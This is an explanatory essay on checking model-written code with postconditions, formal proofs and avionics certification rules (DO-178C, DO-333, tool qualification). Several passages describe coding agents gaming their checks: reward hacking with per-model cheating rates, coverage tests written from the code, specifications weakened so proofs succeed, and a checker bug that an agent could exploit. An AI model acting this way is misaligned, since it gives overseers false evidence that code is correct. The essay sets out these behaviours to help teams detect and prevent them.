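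In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2024) had models write postconditions from comments and documentation. These caught 64 real bugs in Defects4J, or one in eight according to Lahiri, including some that Daikon, a well-known older tool, had missed. Daikon infers rules from how a program behaves when it runs, so if the tyre software always treats a silent sensor as zero pressure, it can infer that as a rule. A comment written by a person, by contrast, is at least partly independent of the code.

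The models missed seven bugs in eight, but catching the eighth is still useful, especially since the models needed only text that the projects already had. In a project without good comments, a model has less information about what the code should do. A postcondition written from the tyre prompt could not include the 10 seconds, because they weren't in the prompt.

Lahiri proposes measuring whether a postcondition is *sound*, meaning that it accepts correct results, and *complete*, meaning that it rejects wrong ones. To estimate completeness, a tool alters a correct result in various ways and counts how many of the altered versions the postcondition rejects. This resembles mutation testing, but the tool plants faults in the results instead of the code, so a team can do it before any code exists.

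Lahiri's two conditions for removing duplicates accept the correct result 1, 3, 4, so they are sound on that example. They reject 1, 2, 3, 4 but not 4, 3, 1, 1, so a tool that tried only these two alterations would give a completeness score of 50%. The method still needs someone to supply the correct result, and the score means little if the alterations don't resemble mistakes that people or models make.

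Lahiri reports that ClassInvGen, a 2025 system, writes rules that must always hold for a whole C++ data structure. It did better than Daikon or simply prompting a model. A few such rules can replace many postconditions for individual functions, so people have less to review.

For the tyre software, a model might propose the plausible rule that the low-pressure warning and the "sensor fault" message never appear together. This rule would decide what happens to an existing warning when the sensor fails, which R1 to R3 leave open, so whoever approves it should realise that they are making a safety decision. Lahiri also notes that current results are mostly for self-contained functions, and asks what a postcondition would mean for software that responds to events over time, as a tyre warning does.

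### When passing the tests becomes the goal

Coding agents commonly run the tests and revise the code until the tests pass. This usually improves the code, but an agent can also pass the tests without doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A team that looks only at the test results will have trouble telling when this has happened.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan reported in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table takes its figures for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models from the tracker and the rest from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

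| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Some of the scenarios are not about programming, so a team can't read these figures as the share of its own passing tests that are misleading. The figures are also imprecise. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank relative to models with similar rates means little. But the difference between 1% and 60% is far too large to be noise, so the same passing test suite can be much weaker evidence with one model than with another.

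A team can reduce the risk by keeping some tests that the agent cannot read or change. Aviation rules require a comparable separation between writing and checking for the most critical software. For the tyre code, the agent might see the test at 180 kPa while the tests at 191 and 192 kPa stay hidden. If the visible test passes and the hidden ones fail, the agent may have misunderstood R1 or written the code just to pass the visible test. In either case, the team knows the code is wrong.

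To catch `upload_readings` as well, someone would have to add a requirement that the software send no data, then run the program while monitoring the network connection.

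## What does a mathematical proof of the code add?

A test of the tyre software covers one sequence of readings, and even a million random tests leave most sequences untried. A *program verifier* tries to prove that code meets its specification for every input the specification allows. Engineers used to reserve such proofs for small, critical programs because specialists took years to write them. Language models now write proofs too, so people are needed for a different part of the work.

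### How a verifier checks R1

A verifier needs the specification in a formal language. Besides postconditions, that specification can contain *preconditions*, which must hold before the code runs. Suppose the sensor is due to send one reading per second and the car runs `check_pressure` every second, marking a missing reading as invalid. That timing is a precondition. Leaving aside R2, which covers switching the warning off, the team could write R1 as a postcondition in two parts:

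- *low*(*t*) is true if, for every whole number *k* from 0 to 10, the reading at second *t* − *k* is valid and below 192 kPa.
- If the warning was off at second *t* − 1, it is on at second *t* exactly when *low*(*t*) is true.

Eleven readings one second apart span 10 seconds. The software doesn't have to store all eleven, so suppose the agent keeps a counter, *n*, which starts at 0:

```
if (valid && pressure < 192) {
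    if (n < 11) n = n + 1;
} else {
    n = 0;
}
if (n == 11) warning = true;
```

The postcondition doesn't mention *n*. To connect the two, the verifier needs an *invariant*, a statement that stays true however long the program runs. Here the invariant is that *n* equals the number of valid readings below 192 kPa in an unbroken run up to the latest one, with the count stopping at 11. The verifier then works as follows:

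1. It checks that the invariant holds at the start. No reading has arrived and *n* is 0, so it does.
2. It assumes that the invariant held before some reading, without fixing the reading or how long the car has been running, and translates the code into formulas that relate the old values to the new ones.
3. It adds a formula stating that something went wrong on this reading, either because the invariant no longer holds or because the warning differs from what the postcondition requires.
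4. It passes all the formulas to a *solver*, which looks for values that satisfy them together. Any such values are a counterexample. If the solver shows that there are none, the code can't go wrong on any reading, and therefore can't go wrong on a drive of any length.

If the agent had typed "192 or below", the solver could return a pressure of exactly 192 with *n* at 10, because the code would turn on a warning the postcondition forbids. The first version of the tyre code would fail on a single reading of 191 kPa.

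Most automatic verifiers use *SMT solvers*, which handle arithmetic and logic together. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Amazon's cloud business runs them a billion times a day to check the security of its storage. SMT solvers accept only fairly simple logical statements, so for harder theorems people use an *interactive theorem prover* such as Lean or Rocq, in which a person or a model writes the proof and the tool checks each step.

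The programming language Dafny has a built-in SMT-based verifier, but the verifier often can't find an invariant by itself. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes this as a barrier for ordinary developers, most of whom have never studied the logic involved, and proposes a tool that uses a language model to supply the missing invariants. Using a model for this is safe because the verifier rejects any invariant that doesn't hold.

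*Bounded model checking* takes less effort and doesn't need an invariant. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes how the tool unrolls the program for a fixed number of steps and uses a solver to search for a violation within them. Sixty steps would cover the first minute of driving. To cover drives of any length, the tool has to add a form of induction similar to the argument above.

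### What the formal version settles

The prompt was a request for a warning "when a tyre is low". R1 added the threshold and the delay but doesn't specify whether a missing reading restarts the 10-second count. In the formal version it does, because the formula requires all eleven readings to be valid.

Suppose a tyre is flat and its failing sensor drops every tenth reading. The software never receives eleven valid readings in a row, so the low-pressure warning never comes on. R3 doesn't help, because it applies only after 30 seconds without a valid reading. The driver would see no message however far they drove, and the verifier would still report that `check_pressure` is correct.

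This proof also doesn't cover the upload. The team could use a *frame condition*, which lists everything a function may change, to forbid `check_pressure` from changing anything except the counter and the warning. But `upload_readings` is a separate function, so it violates nothing unless somebody writes a rule for the whole program.

### Specifications that accept too much

The two measures that Lahiri proposes for postconditions also apply to formal specifications. A specification is sound if it accepts the correct outputs, and its completeness is the share of altered outputs it rejects. A specification that GPT-4 wrote for a small Dafny exercise shows why these measures are useful. The function returns the elements that two arrays have in common. GPT-4 wrote two postconditions, which require that every element of the result is in both arrays and that no element appears in the result twice.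 Expert reviewers rated this specification "strong".

For the arrays 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3. The table shows four altered results, each checked first against GPT-4's condition and then against a corrected one. Both versions include the rule against duplicates.

| Result | If an element is in the result, it is in both arrays | An element is in the result exactly when it is in both arrays |
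|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (correct) | Accepted | Accepted |
| 2, 3, 1 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 2 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Empty list | Accepted | Rejected |

Both versions are sound on this test, but the first has a completeness of 50% and the second 100%. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first version, and Dafny would prove it correct. The repair changed an implication ("if") to an equivalence ("exactly when"), which takes one extra character in Dafny.

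Specifications of this kind often contain phrases such as "for every *x*", which a computer can't check by running them. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), in which Lahiri introduced the method, therefore tests these specifications symbolically, by reasoning about the formula for a given input and output. Across the evaluation, the method exposed three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones with copy-and-paste errors, all of which the human reviewers had missed.

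The choice of alterations matters because a tool that only added elements to the result would have given GPT-4's specification a score of 100%. The 2024 paper also acknowledges that no algorithm can guarantee that a specification matches what the user intended.

Models are especially likely to write weak specifications when they work from finished code. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a C function that adds two numbers from a block of memory and stores the sum at an address chosen by the caller. A model wrote a postcondition stating only that the function returns 0 or −1, its codes for success and failure. The verifier Frama-C reported a full proof, although the postcondition doesn't mention the sum.

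A better tool added the frame condition that the function may change only the chosen address, and Frama-C proved that too. But if the numbers are 3 and 5 and the caller chooses the address where the 5 is stored, the function overwrites the 5 with a 3 before reading it, and stores 6 instead of 8. The specification needed a precondition that the two areas of memory don't overlap. Zhou and colleagues' own system, which analyses the code for such overlaps before asking the model for a specification, got the frame conditions right for 92.9% of 84 functions from real C programs, nearly three times the previous best rate.

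### What models have proved so far

Some of the best results come from fields where people had already written down in detail what they wanted. 3DGen, which Lahiri describes and helped to build, starts from RFCs, the public documents that define internet protocols. Several agents translate the prose into 3D, a small formal language for describing data formats, and automatically generated tests help them correct the translation. A compiler then turns the description into C or Rust code that reads incoming data, with a proof that the code matches the description and doesn't misuse memory. The system has produced code for 20 formats, including ones used to look up web addresses and encrypt connections. However, if the agents misread the length of a field in the RFC and the tests miss it, the code will have the same mistake despite the proof.

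Ordinary engineering requirements are harder to translate. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) introduces SpecVerify, which uses a model to turn English requirements into checks that a verifier can run on C code. On nine systems from a Lockheed Martin benchmark, SpecVerify was 46.5% accurate, about the same as NASA's tool CoCoSim. CoCoSim needs people to rewrite the requirements in a restricted form of English first, so matching it with much less manual work is some progress. The sample is small, and stronger models have appeared since. Cordeiro, who leads the development of the verifier that SpecVerify uses, also co-wrote the survey.

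In 2026, agents began to produce proved software on a larger scale. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had them write security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof. The agents wrote code, ran the verifier GNATprove and revised the code until it passed. The software includes encryption, several secure-connection protocols and a chat client. GNATprove generated 49,280 formulas and proved them all. Supervising the agents cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand.

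The proofs cover what selected encryption functions compute. For the rest of the code, they establish only that it has no run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array. *The Prover Is the Judge* also reports that GNATprove alone could not detect some of the defects.

The largest project has a similar limit. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which feed a program random data to try to make it crash. Claude turned those tests into formal specifications and proved that the programs never crash, misuse memory or fail one of their own built-in checks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a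 Russian technology news report, the proofs total about 180 million lines. The proof for one program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including some security holes. But the first version of the tyre code could pass a proof of this kind, because it doesn't crash when a sensor dies but shows the wrong message. Claude needed a fuller specification to prove more than the absence of crashes. For example, it showed that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows that format's RFC, but no RFC exists for the tyre warning.

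### A product that promises all of it

AdaCore, which develops SPARK, sells tools to makers of aircraft, trains and medical devices. In November 2026, its *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* presented GNAT Foundry, a product that combines AI code generation, SPARK proof and links to a full set of requirements. If it works as described, a reviewer could start at R1, follow a link to `check_pressure` and find a proof there instead of a test.

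This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it claims that GNAT Foundry "proves every line". A verifier proves particular properties of a program, so the slogan means little unless a buyer knows which ones. The company's engineers have published more modest results. In one experiment, an agent automatically translated part of a control system for unmanned vehicles from C++ into SPARK. The engineer asked how far the proof could go automatically and answered, "not very far!" The system had no comprehensive requirements to prove the code against.

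A July 2026 post describes how an AdaCore engineer's AI agent proved, without help, that the code for a simulated Mars rover had no run-time errors. The agent also wrote its own specifications of the rover's intended behaviour, but had mixed success proving that the code met them. Those specifications are what a person most needs to check.

### Thirteen million lines and one statement

Mathematics gives the clearest sign of how much easier proof writing has become. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s in a 129-page paper that experts took months to check. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began leading a multi-year project to write a proof that a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports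 that Claude finished such a proof in 11 days, working largely autonomously. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard acknowledged that Claude had finished first in the title of a post on his blog, Xena's *FLT* (2026).

Nobody has to read the 13 million lines to trust the result. Lean checked them, and Anthropic used another program to confirm that the statement Claude proved matched the one in Mathlib, the mathematicians' shared library. Without that comparison, a reader would have to check that Claude hadn't proved a slightly different, easier theorem.

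Software teams can copy the first step but usually not the second. Mathematicians have agreed on the meaning of Fermat's Last Theorem for centuries, but the tyre team agreed on R1 last week, in English. No library contains the correct formal statement of a tyre warning, and the same agent that wrote the code may also have written the formal version of R1. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that a model's nonsense does no harm in a proof because the checker rejects it, and predicts that the challenge will move to defining the specification.

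The verification company Runtime Verification has found the same in its own work. An Anthropic manager had reported getting 16 bug fixes by having Claude formalise a program in Lean. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcomed the fixes but pointed out that such a run doesn't establish that the program is correct. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells help with specifications, but the Dafny exercise supports the argument.

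### Who approves the specification?

If people no longer read the code, they have to read and approve the formal specification instead. The formal R1 is about as long as the code that implements it, so for `check_pressure` alone the team would save almost no reading. The saving is much larger when one rule governs thousands of lines of code, such as a rule that only administrators may receive administrator access.

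That rule is an example from GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research. The tool reads the team's code, asks questions about the intended behaviour and records the answers in a document that two reviewers must approve. The parts that can be made formal become postconditions for Verus, a verifier for Rust, and tests cover the rest. If the specification contradicts itself, the tool returns the conflict to the team to resolve. Each result shows whether it rests on a proof or on tests. GitHub Next hasn't published measurements of whether this approach catches more mistakes.

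The prototype is partly a response to what GitHub Next calls "vibe verification", in which a model writes its own specification using statements that are easy to prove but rule out almost nothing. An agent told to make the proof succeed can either fix the code or weaken the specification. A team can prevent the agent from weakening the specification by storing the postconditions where it can't edit them and requiring a named person to approve every change to them.

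A reviewer's approval is useful only if the reviewer understands the consequences. The experts who rated the Dafny specification overlooked the empty list even though they knew the language. Most of the tyre team would probably approve the formal R1, but they might well object to a concrete case: "The tyre is flat and every tenth reading is missing. The driver sees no warning. Is that right?" TiCoder uses questions like this to choose between programs, and a tool could also generate them from a specification.

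Once people have approved a formal rule, it remains in force after the conversation that produced it ends. Eisele (2026), in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, used two formal tools alongside ordinary tests to enforce one rule about a shop's inventory after the coding agent's prompt was gone. A later agent that breaks such a rule gets an error even if it has never seen the original request, but the reason for the rule still has to be recorded separately.

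### What the proof takes for granted

The proof of R1 assumes that `check_pressure` runs once per second. If the processor is overloaded and runs it every two seconds, eleven readings take 20 seconds and the warning comes 10 seconds late, even though the proof is correct. Some verifiers can include timing (Dantas and colleagues describe how ESBMC encodes it as whole-number constraints), but the engineers still have to measure how long the real processor takes. A sensor that reads 30 kPa too high would also delay the warning and might prevent it, since the software can only compare the number it receives with 192.

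Proofs about source code assume that the compiler translates it correctly. Anthropic avoided this assumption by working on the compiled machine code, but then needed a mathematical model of the machine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover 239 specified starting points in the libraries and inputs below 64 megabytes, on a model of one type of processor running Linux. The proofs don't cover a phone with a different type of processor, because it runs different machine code.

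The proof checker can be faulty too. Kleppmann wrote in December 2025 that it was "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker". Nine months later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug in Lean that let the security firm get a tiny bogus proof of the theorem past the checker. The firm exploited the bug deliberately, and its proof was separate from Anthropic's. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. An agent trained to make proofs pass might find a similar bug without being asked, so a second, independently written checker is worth running for critical software.

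Testing the finished product remains the best way to catch many of these problems. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* lists checking the compiled code and its behaviour among the tasks that remain after a SPARK proof, and notes that the formal conditions can also serve as run-time checks during testing. The tyre team could leave the postcondition for R1 switched on during track tests to see whether the real hardware ever violates it. Aviation authorities have separate guidance, DO-333, on when a proof can replace testing as evidence.

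Assumptions can have trace links just as requirements do. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which uses SPARK for critical software, publishes a table called *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* that links each assumption the verifier makes to the process step or peer review that covers it. These include assumptions about how proved code interacts with unproved code. In the tyre team's table, "`check_pressure` runs once per second" would get its own row, and the team would have to link it to a measurement from the car.

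## What does avionics certification ask of code that a model wrote?

Aviation authorities require more than passing tests for the software in an airliner. The manufacturer also has to show which requirement each part of the code implements, who checked it, and which parts the tests never reached. DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, describes this evidence. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed it in 2011, and EUROCAE publishes it under the name ED-12C.

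Airworthiness regulations require an aircraft's systems to perform their intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, but they hardly mention software. Regulators address software in guidance, which recognises DO-178C without making it law. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognised DO-178C in its Advisory Circular AC 20-115D in 2017. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a matching document, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), which accepts DO-178C as one way of showing compliance. A company may propose another way, but it must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and get EASA's approval.

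A company needs the same evidence for code that a model wrote as for code that a person wrote. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, holds companies responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created".

Some manufacturers still use processes based on DO-178B, the 1992 version. EASA lets them keep those processes for new software under several conditions, including that neither the processes nor the development environment has changed significantly. A company that starts using a coding agent would struggle to meet that condition, and EASA would then expect it to move to DO-178C.

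### Five levels of evidence

Engineers first assess how a failure of the software would affect the aircraft, and this determines the software's assurance level. Each level has *objectives*, which are things the company must show, such as that the source code complies with the design. Some objectives require *independence*, meaning that someone other than the person who produced an item must check it.

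| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much higher workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience or a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
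| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Level A, which covers the most critical software, has only nine more objectives than level C but requires independence for six times as many. The checks are therefore much the same at both levels, and the main difference is who carries them out.

The required evidence drops most between levels C and D. At level D, nobody has to review the source code or measure how much of it the tests run, and EASA doesn't count the source code as part of the approved design data. The company still has to test the program against its main requirements, but a fully compliant team might never notice a function that a model added without being asked.

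### A cabin warning, from requirement to code

The air in an airliner's cabin is thinner at cruising height than on the ground. *Cabin altitude* is the height at which the outside air has the same pressure as the cabin air. It normally stays below about 8,000 feet. If it climbs much higher, the crew need to put on oxygen masks while they can still think clearly.

Suppose a team is writing the cabin-altitude warning software, which the safety assessment has put at level A. The table shows how the warning might appear in the documents that DO-178C calls for, using invented but typical entries.

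| Item | Content | What a reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Warn the crew when cabin altitude exceeds 10,000 feet | It reflects what the aircraft needs |
| High-level requirement, H1 | Once start-up checks have finished, turn on the warning within one second of a valid reading above 10,000 feet | It agrees with the system requirement, and a test could show whether the software meets it |
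| Low-level requirement, L1 | Every 0.1 seconds, set `warning` to true if the reading is valid, it is above 10,000 feet and `ready` is true, and otherwise to false | It satisfies H1 |
| Code | `warning = valid && cabin_alt > 10000 && ready;` | It does what L1 specifies and nothing else |
| Test | With `ready` true, send valid readings of 10,000 and then 10,001 feet, and expect the warning only for the second | The expected results come from the requirement |

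A *high-level requirement* describes what the software must do, seen from outside. A *low-level requirement* is detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. A failed sensor would be covered by a separate requirement. Each item has a trace link to the one above it, and the tests and their results have links too.

The low-level requirement, L1, makes this process far safer for model-written code than the tyre team's one-sentence prompt, because it leaves the model almost nothing to guess. The threshold also has a known source. US rules for large aircraft use 10,000 feet for this warning, while the tyre team's 192 kPa may have come from the model itself. But somebody has to write L1, and if a team gives that job to a model too, the model guesses when it writes the requirement instead of when it writes the code.

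At level A, someone other than the author must confirm that the code complies with L1. DO-178C predates coding agents and doesn't settle who the author of model-written code is. The FAA roadmap advises treating AI as a tool and never as a person who can be accountable, which suggests that the author is the engineer who used the model. A colleague would then do the review. If a second model did it instead, that model would be another tool, and the team would need evidence that it is trustworthy.

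### Requirements that appear during design

Pressure sensors sometimes produce a stray reading, so a programmer or a coding agent might add a filter. Suppose the team writes the filter down as L2: "Treat a reading as invalid if it differs by more than 500 feet from the last valid one." H1 doesn't require this filter, so L2 is a derived requirement.

In a slow leak, L2 works well. Successive readings differ by only a few feet, and the warning comes on just above 10,000.

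Now suppose a window fails at cruising height, and cabin altitude climbs steadily from 8,000 to 38,000 feet in five seconds, rising 600 feet between readings. The software rejects the first of these readings and keeps 8,000 as the last valid value. Every later reading is further from 8,000, so it rejects those too. The crew gets no low-pressure warning when they most need it. A mathematical proof would still confirm that the code implements L2 perfectly.

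DO-178C requires developers to send every derived requirement, with the reason for it, to the people responsible for the aircraft's safety assessment. They know how fast a cabin can lose pressure, which the programmer may not.

This works only if somebody recognises that the requirement is derived. An agent could put the filter in the code without writing L2, or it could write L2 and link it to H1 as if H1 implied it. In the first case, a reviewer who compares the code with L1 should find the extra lines. The second case is harder to spot, because every link is in place and L2 looks like ordinary detail. A team that lets a model draft low-level requirements should have a person check whether each one is implied by the requirement above it.

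### Finding code that nobody asked for

Suppose the agent also adds this line so that technicians can silence the warning on the ground:

```
if (maint_mode) warning = false;
```

No requirement mentions a maintenance mode. A reviewer who traces the code back to the requirements should notice this but might not, and DO-178C provides a second check called *structural coverage*. The team runs the tests it derived from the requirements, and a tool records which parts of the code run. None of those tests sets `maint_mode`, so the tool reports that `warning = false` never ran.

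The team then has to explain the gap. If it forgot a test, it writes one. If it wants to keep the maintenance mode, it writes a derived requirement and sends it to the safety assessment. Otherwise it removes the line.

Coverage does not catch unrequested code that runs all the time. If the agent had added a function that sends every reading to a server, like the upload in the tyre software, every test would run it and the coverage report would show no gap. Finding it depends on the reviewer or on a separate analysis of *data coupling*, which examines how parts of a program exchange data. EASA notes that this analysis relies on the designers having specified those exchanges properly.

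An agent could also hide the gap. If someone tells it to bring coverage up to 100%, it can read the code, find `maint_mode` and write a test that sets it. The coverage report then looks complete. The test doesn't count as evidence under DO-178C, because it was written from the code and traces to no requirement, but a reviewer has to check which requirement the test traces to in order to notice.

*Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example of a test that checks even less. The function converts a sensor's raw reading into a temperature. A model-written test calls the function and compares the result with an expected value that it gets by calling the same function again. Running the function raises coverage, but the test can't fail as long as the function gives the same answer twice.

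### Four tests instead of eight

The required test coverage depends on the level. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make each decision come out both true and false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

The code for L1 is a single statement, so one test would satisfy level C, and two would satisfy level B. At level A, the team has to consider three conditions joined by "and". Each can be true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Four are enough:

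| Test | Reading is valid | Above 10,000 feet | Start-up checks finished | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | On |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Off |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Off |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Off |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the reading is valid, and the warning changes, so validity affects the outcome by itself. Comparing test 1 with tests 3 and 4 shows the same for the other two conditions. In the four remaining combinations, at least two conditions are false, so changing any one condition leaves the warning off and can't show that condition's effect.

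A decision with *n* conditions joined by "and" has 2ⁿ combinations but needs only *n* + 1 tests. For 10 conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

These four tests would catch an "or" in place of one of the "ands", but they might not catch a wrong number. If the code used 11,000 feet instead of 10,000 and the team tested at 5,000 and 20,000 feet, all four would pass with full coverage. Coverage also can't reveal a condition that the model left out. If `ready` were missing, three tests would fully cover the remaining two conditions. The team would find both mistakes by deriving tests from L1, which requires a test just above 10,000 feet and another with `ready` false.

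At level A, the company must also account for machine code the compiler added that doesn't correspond to any line of source code.

### When does a tool need qualification?

These checks take effort, so a team would like to skip some of them when a tool has done the work. This is acceptable if the tool is qualified, and a companion document, DO-330, describes the evidence required. A tool needs qualification only if the team uses it to remove, reduce or automate a DO-178C activity without verifying the tool's output.

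DO-178C sorts such tools under three criteria based on the harm an unnoticed mistake could do. The criterion and the software's level together determine which of five tool qualification levels applies, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| Criterion | What an unchecked mistake could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
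| 2 | Miss an error, when the team has also dropped some other check because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A model that writes the cabin-altitude code falls under criterion 1 if nobody checks what it writes, and at level A it would need TQL-1. A model that checks the code against a style guide falls under criterion 3. If the team also used a clean result from that model to justify dropping some of its tests, criterion 2 would apply.

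The TQL-1 requirements for a tool are roughly the same as the level A requirements for the aircraft's own software. The developer of a code generator would have to specify exactly which inputs the tool accepts and what it must produce for each. The developer would also have to trace the tool's design and code to those requirements and test the tool to MC/DC. The team using the generator would then have to show that it works as required in their own development environment.

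Some conventional code generators have met this standard. They use fixed rules to translate diagrams or formulas from a precisely defined language into C. For example, a block labelled AND might always become `&&`, and an engineer can test that rule and find the part of the generator that implements it.

### Why language models fit these rules badly

Charrier (2026), of the software company Wind River, gave a presentation called *AI-Based Tooling* at a workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. Charrier asked whether an AI tool could be qualified so that its output counted without human involvement, and thought that a model's output is always an approximation, which doesn't suit a process built on predictable tools. Seres concluded that qualification is "currently not feasible for LLMs".

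A model is hard to qualify partly because it can answer the same request differently each time. Testing it on an input therefore doesn't show what it will do with that input in future, as it would for a conventional generator. Updates are also an obstacle because EASA expects an impact analysis when a qualified tool or its environment changes. The vendor of a hosted model may replace it every few months, while an airliner's software may need maintenance for decades.

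A team could solve both problems by running a fixed copy of an open model on its own computers with random sampling turned off. The tool would then give repeatable answers, and nobody could update it without the team's knowledge. But a repeatable answer can still be wrong, and a slight change in the wording of L1 could lead to quite different code.

The missing operational requirements are a more fundamental obstacle. "Given a requirement in English, write C code that satisfies it" is not precise enough to test, because someone would have to decide what satisfies each possible English sentence. TQL-1 also requires trace links within the tool, and a neural network has no parts that correspond to individual requirements. The FAA roadmap describes this difficulty for neural networks that run in aircraft, whose weights can't be traced to a higher-level requirement, but it applies equally to networks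 that write code. A team could narrow the model's task to one they can specify exactly, such as translating a formal notation into C, but conventional generators already do that.

Models that only check work have better prospects. TQL-5 mainly requires the user to state what the tool should do and show that it does it, without evidence about how the developer built it. Even so, Charrier asked whether anyone could estimate a model's false positives and false negatives. A team might show that a model finds 95% of planted errors, but DO-330 gives no rule for deciding whether 95% is enough. Human reviewers also miss errors, and nobody asks them for a measured detection rate. The FAA acknowledges that existing aviation practice is vulnerable to human error in testing and tracing.

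### Leaving the model unqualified

A team can avoid the problem by verifying everything the model produces instead of relying on the model to be right. Avionics teams already treat most compilers this way. They run their tests on the compiled program, which gives them a good chance of catching compiler errors, and they usually don't need to qualify the compiler.

EASA (2026) applied the same reasoning to AI in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification". But if a safety-related activity relies on an output without such verification, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

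For the cabin-altitude warning, the model could write the code from L1, but the team would still do all the checking. An engineer who didn't prompt the model would review the code against L1, and people would derive the tests from the requirements.

The conditions become harder to meet as the model does more. If it also drafts the tests, someone has to compare every expected result with the requirement, which takes about as much thought as working out the result. If it drafts the trace links, someone has to confirm each one. A team can safely have a second model look for mistakes if people still do the full review. If they skip the functions that the second model approved, they are relying on its output and again have to consider whether it needs to be qualified.

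Seres, whose company sells the space industry software for managing this kind of process, also wants teams to label every AI-generated item and record whether a person has reviewed it. Without labels, a project can't distinguish the output of an unqualified tool from human work. Labels matter less for level A source code, since somebody has to review all of it anyway. They are more useful for items that get lighter checks, such as level D code, and for showing that a reviewer didn't also prompt the model.

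Charrier concluded that "we need a human in the loop" until the qualification standard changes. The same presentation lists two promising uses of AI: generating tests from natural-language descriptions and writing requirements for existing code. The second needs particular care because requirements recovered from code can repeat the code's mistakes. Given only the code for the cabin warning, a model would report the 500-foot filter as intended behaviour.

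Neither Charrier nor Seres describes a certified product that contains model-written code, so their advice is based on how the standards work, not on experience getting such a product approved.

### What a proof can replace

A *formal methods* supplement, DO-333, lets a company use mathematical proof for some objectives that it would otherwise meet by review or testing. EASA recognises the supplement but only allows companies to use it with DO-178C. For the cabin warning, a verifier could prove that, for every possible reading, `warning` is true exactly when all three conditions in L1 hold. The team could then drop its tests of the code against L1.

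DO-333 sets conditions that address several weaknesses of proofs. The specification must be written in a notation with an exact meaning. The method must be *sound*, meaning that it never reports a property as proved when the property could be false. The team must justify every assumption, such as that the processor runs the code every 0.1 seconds. Someone must also confirm that the formal version of L1 means the same as the English one.

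A team that replaces tests with proofs can no longer use those tests to measure structural coverage. DO-333 instead requires the team to show that the requirements are complete and that the code contains no unintended data flows and nothing extra. The completeness condition would rule out a specification that an empty list could satisfy, like GPT-4's for the two arrays. A proof that the cabin software never crashes would earn credit only for that property.

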